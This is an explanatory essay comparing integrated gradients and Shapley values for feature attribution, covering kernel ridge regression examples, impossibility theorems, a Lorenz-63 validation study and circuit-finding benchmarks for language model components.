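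An age of 38 is realistic, but the training data contain no race value of 0.5, so they don't directly determine the models' slope there. That slope can affect the scores even if it doesn't affect any prediction. For example, if a feature b can only be 0 or 1, the models x1·b and x1·b² give the same output for every possible case. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients splits the first model's output into 1/2 and 1/2 and the second's into 1/3 and 2/3. The Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 for both models.

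The same thing can happen in kernel ridge regression. If we replaced the Gaussian factor for race with a straight line between its two real values, the similarities among the training examples, the fitted coefficients, the prediction for every real defendant and the Shapley values would all stay the same, but the integrated gradients scores would generally change.

A Shapley value for race would be a weighted average of 64 comparisons, one for each way of setting each of the other six features to one man's value or the other's. Each comparison switches the recorded race from one category to the other and keeps the other features fixed. That is easier to interpret than a slope at 0.5, though it still describes the fitted model, not a causal effect of race. The integrated gradients score for race changed sign among models that fit almost equally well. *Partial Order in Chaos* reports no Shapley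 values for these models, so it is unknown whether the Shapley value for race would change sign too.

Shapley values also rely on unrealistic inputs, because they mix values from the input and the baseline that may never occur together. Sundararajan and Najmi note that with a black baseline, integrated gradients passes through darker versions of a photograph, while the Shapley value mixes black pixels with original ones. In a Gaussian kernel model, a reference point may coincide with one of these mixed cases and lie far from both the input and the baseline. It then adds half its coefficient to one feature's score and subtracts half from the other's, even though it contributes almost nothing to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline.

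A baseline that resembles the input reduces this problem. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) explain a model's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex were prominent when the baseline was the general population, but when it was older men, sex no longer mattered and physical activity mattered much more. Using older men as the baseline also creates fewer implausible mixtures of a young woman's measurements and an old man's.

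Modellers usually store a categorical feature with more than two values as several columns of zeros and ones. If the Shapley calculation switches these columns separately, some of the inputs it uses belong to two categories or to none. Switching all of the feature's columns together avoids this, but it generally changes their total Shapley value. In a product of three features, for example, each gets a third of the score, but if two of them switch together, the pair gets half instead of two thirds. With integrated gradients, adding up the columns' scores gives the same result as treating them as one feature.

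### Matching the method to the model and the question

| Model | Method that fits better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | Shapley value | The slopes are zero almost everywhere, and fast exact algorithms exist for trees |
| Neural network with thousands of inputs | Integrated gradients | One gradient gives the slopes of all inputs |
| Logistic regression, explained as a probability | Integrated gradients | It has a closed form, while exact Shapley values averaged over a background distribution are intractable in general |
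| Model with mostly binary features | Shapley value | It uses only values that occur |
| Gaussian kernel ridge regression with continuous features | Either | Exact scores are cheap for both |

Feng and colleagues recommend the Shapley value for tabular data because it also works for tree models. When both methods are available, the choice depends more on what the user wants to know. Integrated gradients suits features that can change by degrees, such as a dose, a price or an income, when the user wants to know how the output built up as they all changed together. If each feature either changes or doesn't, as when a lender asks what difference each of several conditions made, the Shapley value fits better.

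For kernel ridge regression, a user with no strong reason to prefer either method can compute both matrices and keep the statements that hold under both. In the small model, every model in the set ranks feature 1 above feature 2 under both methods, but the positive sign of feature 2's score holds only under integrated gradients.

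## What can be concluded about a model from these scores?

Integrated gradients gives feature 1 of the small model a score of 5. A reader might take that number in any of these ways:

- As a share of the gap: feature 1 accounts for 5 of the 8 units between the output at the baseline and the output at the input.
- As an effect near the input: raising feature 1 a little from its present value would raise the output.
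- As a role in the world: feature 1 promotes whatever the model predicts.

The claim about the gap is true by construction if we accept the baseline and the rule for dividing interactions. The score alone does not support either of the other two claims.

A feature's score does not necessarily show the feature's role in the world. Suppose x1 is a sensor reading equal to a signal plus background noise, x2 measures the noise alone, and the noise is independent of the signal. The model x1 - x2 then recovers the signal exactly. With a zero baseline and x2 = 3, x2 scores -3. This score correctly describes how the model uses x2, but x2 does not lower the signal and by itself carries no information about it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

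### One score, three slopes

The sign of a score doesn't give the direction of the local effect, even in a model that is linear in its features. If the weight is 2 and the feature is 3 units below its baseline value, the score is -6, but raising the feature raises the output. Dividing the score by the feature's change from baseline, -3, gives the weight. In a non-linear model, this gives only the average slope along the path, and the slope at the input can be quite different.

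Take a single feature with baseline 0 and input 1. These three functions all rise from 0 to 1 between the two points, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1:

| Function | Score | Slope at the input | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2x - x² | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 3x - 2x² | 1 | -1 | 0.88 |

The third function peaks at 0.75 and is decreasing at the input, so someone who increased x because of the function's score would lower the output.

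*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) defines the local reading precisely for classifiers with continuous features. A method is locally faithful in sign if a positive score guarantees that every small enough increase in the feature raises the output and every small enough decrease lowers it, and a negative score guarantees the reverse. The gradient at the input has this property, and Potyka, Yin and Toni prove that the scores from any other method with similar guarantees must have the same sign as the gradient. They conclude that users should prefer the gradient when the data are continuous and the classifier is differentiable.

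Supporters of integrated gradients criticize the plain gradient because it is zero for 2x - x² at x = 1, even though x produced the whole rise from the baseline. Potyka and colleagues reply that a smooth function with zero slope at a point is nearly flat around it, and that averaging the gradient over the path can suggest a steady rise where there is none. I see no real conflict, because the gradient of 0 correctly describes the effect of small changes at the input, while the integrated gradients score of 1 correctly describes the total change from the baseline.

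### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, generalize the one-feature example. They treat using an explanation as a statistical test in which a user sees the scores for one input and answers a yes-or-no question about the model near that input, such as whether the output rises with feature 1. The test's sensitivity is the lowest probability that the user answers yes, among all models for which yes is correct. Its specificity is the lowest probability that the user answers no, among all models for which no is correct.

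A user who ignores the scores and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 - p, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no test based on complete and linear scores can achieve a higher sum, under roughly these assumptions:

- "Linear" needs to hold only for sums of one-feature functions, where each feature's score must come from its own function. Integrated gradients, expected gradients and Shapley values all qualify.
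- The question concerns only a neighbourhood of the input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside it.
- The class of models is rich enough that behaviour inside the neighbourhood doesn't restrict how much the output changes on the way there. Piecewise linear functions have this freedom, so ReLU networks do too.

The proof constructs two additive models with identical scores. Near the input, one rises with feature 1 and the other falls. Because both models are additive, completeness and linearity make feature i's score equal to h_i(x_i) - h_i(z_i), where h_i is the model's function of feature i. Adjusting these functions outside the neighbourhood of the input makes the differences the same in both models. Since the scores are then identical, the test returns yes with the same probability p for both models. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 - p, so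 their sum is at most 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing local behaviour and to two practical tasks: detecting spurious features, which a model should not rely on, and recourse, which means telling a rejected applicant what to change to be accepted.

The theorem covers the worst case, so scores and slopes may still agree in most networks that people train. Completeness and linearity don't guarantee this agreement, and a user who relies on it needs separate evidence from trained networks.

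### Does this apply to a kernel model?

The proof doesn't cover kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel and fixed reference points. These models are analytic, so changing one far from the input also changes it, at least slightly, near the input. However, linear algebra leads to much the same conclusion.

At a given input, the d scores are Φα. The slope in feature i is also a weighted sum of the coefficients, s·α, where s_j is the slope of basis function j at the input. Unless s is a weighted sum of the rows of Φ, one can change α to give the slope any value without changing any of the scores. With a thousand reference points and seven features, s is very unlikely to be such a sum.

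The small model has only three basis functions, and the problem already appears:

| | w = (1, -1, 0.5) | w = (4, 3, -0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 |
| Output at (2, 3) | 8 | 8 |
| Slope in x1 at (2, 3) | 5.5 | -0.5 |
| Slope in x2 at (2, 3) | 5 | -3 |

Both models are smooth polynomials with the same basis, and all their scores are the same. Yet a small increase in either feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

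The conclusion does not hold for model classes so small that the scores determine the coefficients. If the model is w1·x1 + w2·x2 and both features differ from their baseline values, the two scores determine both weights, which are also the model's slopes.

The training data also narrow down which models are possible. With the loss used for the earlier ranges (A = I), the second model's loss is 26 higher than the first's, far more than the tolerance of 0.04 used there, so the second model fits much worse. But a reader who has only the scores can't exclude it.

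### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding what one wants to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly at the relevant inputs. They argue that, once the task is concrete, this simple approach can outperform many more complicated attribution methods.

The smaller the exception that matters, the more evaluations are needed to find it. Suppose a lender wants to know whether a model's output ever falls below some limit within a given neighbourhood of an applicant. If it does so on at least 5% of the neighbourhood, the chance that 59 random queries all miss it is at most 0.95^59, or slightly under 5%. If it does so on only 0.1%, about 3,000 queries are needed for the same confidence. A question about one feature with the others held fixed takes fewer queries, since the points to check lie on a line.

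For models that are linear in their coefficients, the direct question is as easy as the attribution. The slope at an input is a weighted sum of the coefficients, and so is the effect of any specified change, so the range formula for models that fit equally well applies with the new weights in place of a row of Φ. With the same tolerance as before, the small model gives:

| Question about the input (2, 3) | Weights | Range |
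|---|---|---|
| Slope in x1 | (1, 0, 9) | 5.5 ± 1.81 |
| Slope in x2 | (0, 1, 12) | 5 ± 2.41 |
| Effect of raising x2 from 3 to 4 | (0, 1, 14) | 6 ± 2.81 |

All three are positive in every model of the set. This settles the local question, which the scores of 5 and 3 could not settle. But this approach answers only one question at a time, and the user has to know which question to ask. A table of attributions is still useful for deciding what to examine.

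### Is linearity worth requiring?

The impossibility theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity alone doesn't cause the impossibility, because the gradient at the input is linear but not complete, and it gets the direction of small changes right whenever it isn't zero.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness but keep linearity, which they call "a reasonable property for any attribution method to satisfy". They value linearity because it lets them build explanations from parts. They start with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, since people may find it easier to agree on how to explain these. A weighted sum of such functions can approximate any continuous model, and by linearity the explanation of the sum is the same weighted sum of the individual explanations. One choice of scores for the box functions leads to partial dependence and other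 choices lead to other methods, so linearity alone does not determine the method.

For the models discussed here there is a more practical argument: the earlier results on ensembles, ranges and error bars all depend on linearity.

In their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and Raiffa objected to the corresponding axiom for Shapley values because people need not play a combination of two games as if they were separate games. A critic of linear attributions can similarly argue that a sum of two models may behave in ways that neither model does, so its explanation need not be the sum of their explanations.

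Recourse, the change an applicant needs to get approved, gives this objection some support. Suppose one lender's model approves an applicant when x - 2 is at least zero, and another's does when 3x - 3 is at least zero. An applicant with x = 0 needs an increase of 2 for the first and 1 for the second. If the lenders merge and average their models, the new rule is 2x - 2.5, and the applicant needs an increase of 1.25, while the average of the two original increases is 1.5. The required increase is a good explanation of a rejection, but it isn't linear in the model, so requiring all explanations to be linear would rule it out.

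Linearity also doesn't guarantee that similar models get similar scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau add a continuity condition for this purpose: if two models' outputs get closer everywhere, their scores must get closer too. Integrated gradients violates it. Add the ripple

0.01·sin(10,000·(x1 - x2))

to any model, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). No output changes by more than 0.01. But the ripple's slope in x1 is 100 along the whole path, so the first score rises by 100 and the second falls by 100. The Shapley values change by at most 0.01. A kernel model with a wide kernel and moderate coefficients can't contain such a ripple, but a neural network can come closer to it.

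So I would require linearity when the purpose is to compare or average models, and drop it when the question involves a threshold.

### The Lorenz-63 test

Attributions are hard to test because the right answer is usually unknown. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* avoids this problem by using the Lorenz-63 system. The researchers trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the system's state 0.25 time units ahead from its current state. The network explains 99.99% of the variance on held-out data.

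Because the governing equations are known, the researchers could compute the exact slope of the true forecast with respect to each input without using the network. They put these slopes into the methods' formulas to build three references: one for plain gradients, one for methods that multiply a gradient by the input, and one for integrated gradients and Shapley values. The baseline for integrated gradients was the mean state. They then compared seven methods with all three references at 500 states.

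Each family agreed best with the reference built for it. For the two attribution families, the signs of the scores matched their own reference in 90 to 100% of the cases counted and the other family's reference in 65 to 76%. The gap was larger for the sizes of the scores, which had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with their own reference (leaving out one variant that discards negative contributions) but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's. Integrated gradients would therefore have looked like a poor method if judged against the wrong reference.

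Comparing the scores with the reference tests whether the network has learned the true slopes. It can't show that integrated gradients is the right formula, because the reference uses the same formula and the same path.

A good prediction at an input doesn't guarantee that the attribution there reflects the real system. The explanations agreed least with the physics on the stable parts of the two lobes, where the network forecasts best. Small errors in the state don't grow in those regions, so a network can have quite wrong slopes and still forecast well. Between the lobes, errors grow quickly, so the network had to learn the slopes to forecast at all.

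Lorenz-63 is a very favourable case. For full weather models, the paper reviews mixed evidence, all of it about plain gradients. For the storm Xynthia, the gradients of a neural weather model and a physics-based one showed the same narrow band of moisture as the main driver. In another comparison, the neural model GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of ten.

### Components of language models

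Researchers also use integrated gradients to estimate which internal parts of a neural network matter for a given behaviour. The features are then activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In a language model, these come from attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process each word's vector separately.

*Interpretability*, a short post by the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues for this use. Input features such as age and income come with natural axes, but a hidden layer's activations can be described equally well after a rotation, so the post argues that attributions should behave sensibly under rotation. If the activation vector is (3, 4) and the baseline is zero, rotating the axes so that the first points along the vector turns it into (5, 0). The first coordinate should then get all the credit, because the second is zero. Integrating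 along a straight line gives this result, since the second coordinate stays at zero throughout. On a curved path, that coordinate moves away from zero and back, and for some functions it gets a nonzero score.

The post combines this with the usual axioms to single out the straight line. Its proof is a sketch and relies on Friedman's theorem, whose assumptions must be modified to fit neural networks.

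Apollo Research acknowledges that some problems remain open, including the choice of baseline. The baseline could be, for example, zero or the average activation, but a layer's average activation is generally not what the layer would compute from the previous layer's average activation. When the two differ, the scores from successive layers do not add up.

Another question is how to combine the scores from many texts. On a single text, rotation makes it trivial to find which direction mattered, because it is always the direction of the activation vector. Averaging over texts lets positive and negative scores cancel, so the researchers take the square root of the average squared score. Scores of 3 and -3 then combine to 3 instead of 0, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

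One commenter on the post rejected completeness and saw no reason to care about the slope at the baseline. The reply was that scores without such a bound hardly count as attributions. There was also a question about compute, since replacing an activation and rerunning the model takes only one pass. Replacement does take less compute for a single connection. But measuring all connections between two layers with d features each takes about d² passes with replacement, while integrated gradients needs a number proportional to d.

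One can test whether the scores pick out the right components by replacing components' values. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this. One of its tasks is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Each sentence is paired with a counterfactual sentence, for example one with different names. A method ranks the model's components, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones as a circuit and sets the rest to the values they have on the counterfactual sentence.

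The measure is how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives. Write m for the difference between the logits of the original answer and the counterfactual one. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m with the circuit - m with everything replaced) / (m with the full model - m with everything replaced).

If m is 4 for the full model, -2 when everything is replaced, and 2.5 for a circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.5 - (-2)) / (4 - (-2)) = 4.5/6 = 0.75. The benchmark computes faithfulness for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the model, which gives a curve. One summary score, CPR, is the area under this curve, and is higher when circuits include components that help the task. Another, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, and is lower when circuits behave like the full model, including its mistakes.

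Mueller and colleagues ran four language models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters, and also trained a model around a known circuit so that they could check the connections directly. They found that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to mask were best at locating circuits. Integrated gradients is one of the benchmark's baselines, and later work often starts from it. For example, the 2026 paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaces integrated gradients with a modified backward pass called RelP, and reports that RelP works well for connections between large components.

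A learned mask has since performed much better. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train one score per component. At each step they draw a random circuit size, keep that many of the top components (softly, so that gradients can flow) and adjust the scores to preserve the model's answer. Their method averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, against 1.95 for the next best entry. On the public test set, it also beat a version of integrated gradients that they had tuned themselves, by a statistically significant margin.

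Their method is closely related to integrated gradients. Before training, all components have the same score, so each sits at the same fraction of the way from its counterfactual value to its original one. Averaging the gradient over random fractions gives integrated gradients, apart from a weighting of the path and a constant shift. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores equal this result, on average, after one step of plain gradient descent. Unlike a single average along the line, later steps can account for which other components are already in the circuit.

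The full model has a faithfulness of 1, however, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits' outputs favour the right answer much more strongly than the model's do, presumably because the circuits leave out components that make that answer less likely. Such circuits are useful for finding what promotes a behaviour, but they aren't faithful copies of the model. Arora and colleagues point out this weakness, and also that large circuits dominate the score, so even a random ranking gets about 0.25. They propose another measure that gives small circuits more weight, and their method also does well on it.

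In this setting, a score can't even be read as a share of the gap. If a component in one layer copies the output of an earlier one, both get credit for the same effect, so the scores of all the components can add up to much more than the gap. The scores do estimate, with little computation, the effect of replacing each component. One can then check the most promising candidates by actually replacing them.

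The exact results for kernel models don't apply to language models either, because a language model's logits, like the outputs of other neural networks, are linear at most in the weights of the last layer. The scores are still linear in the output, so a component's score for the logit difference is its score for one answer minus its score for the other.
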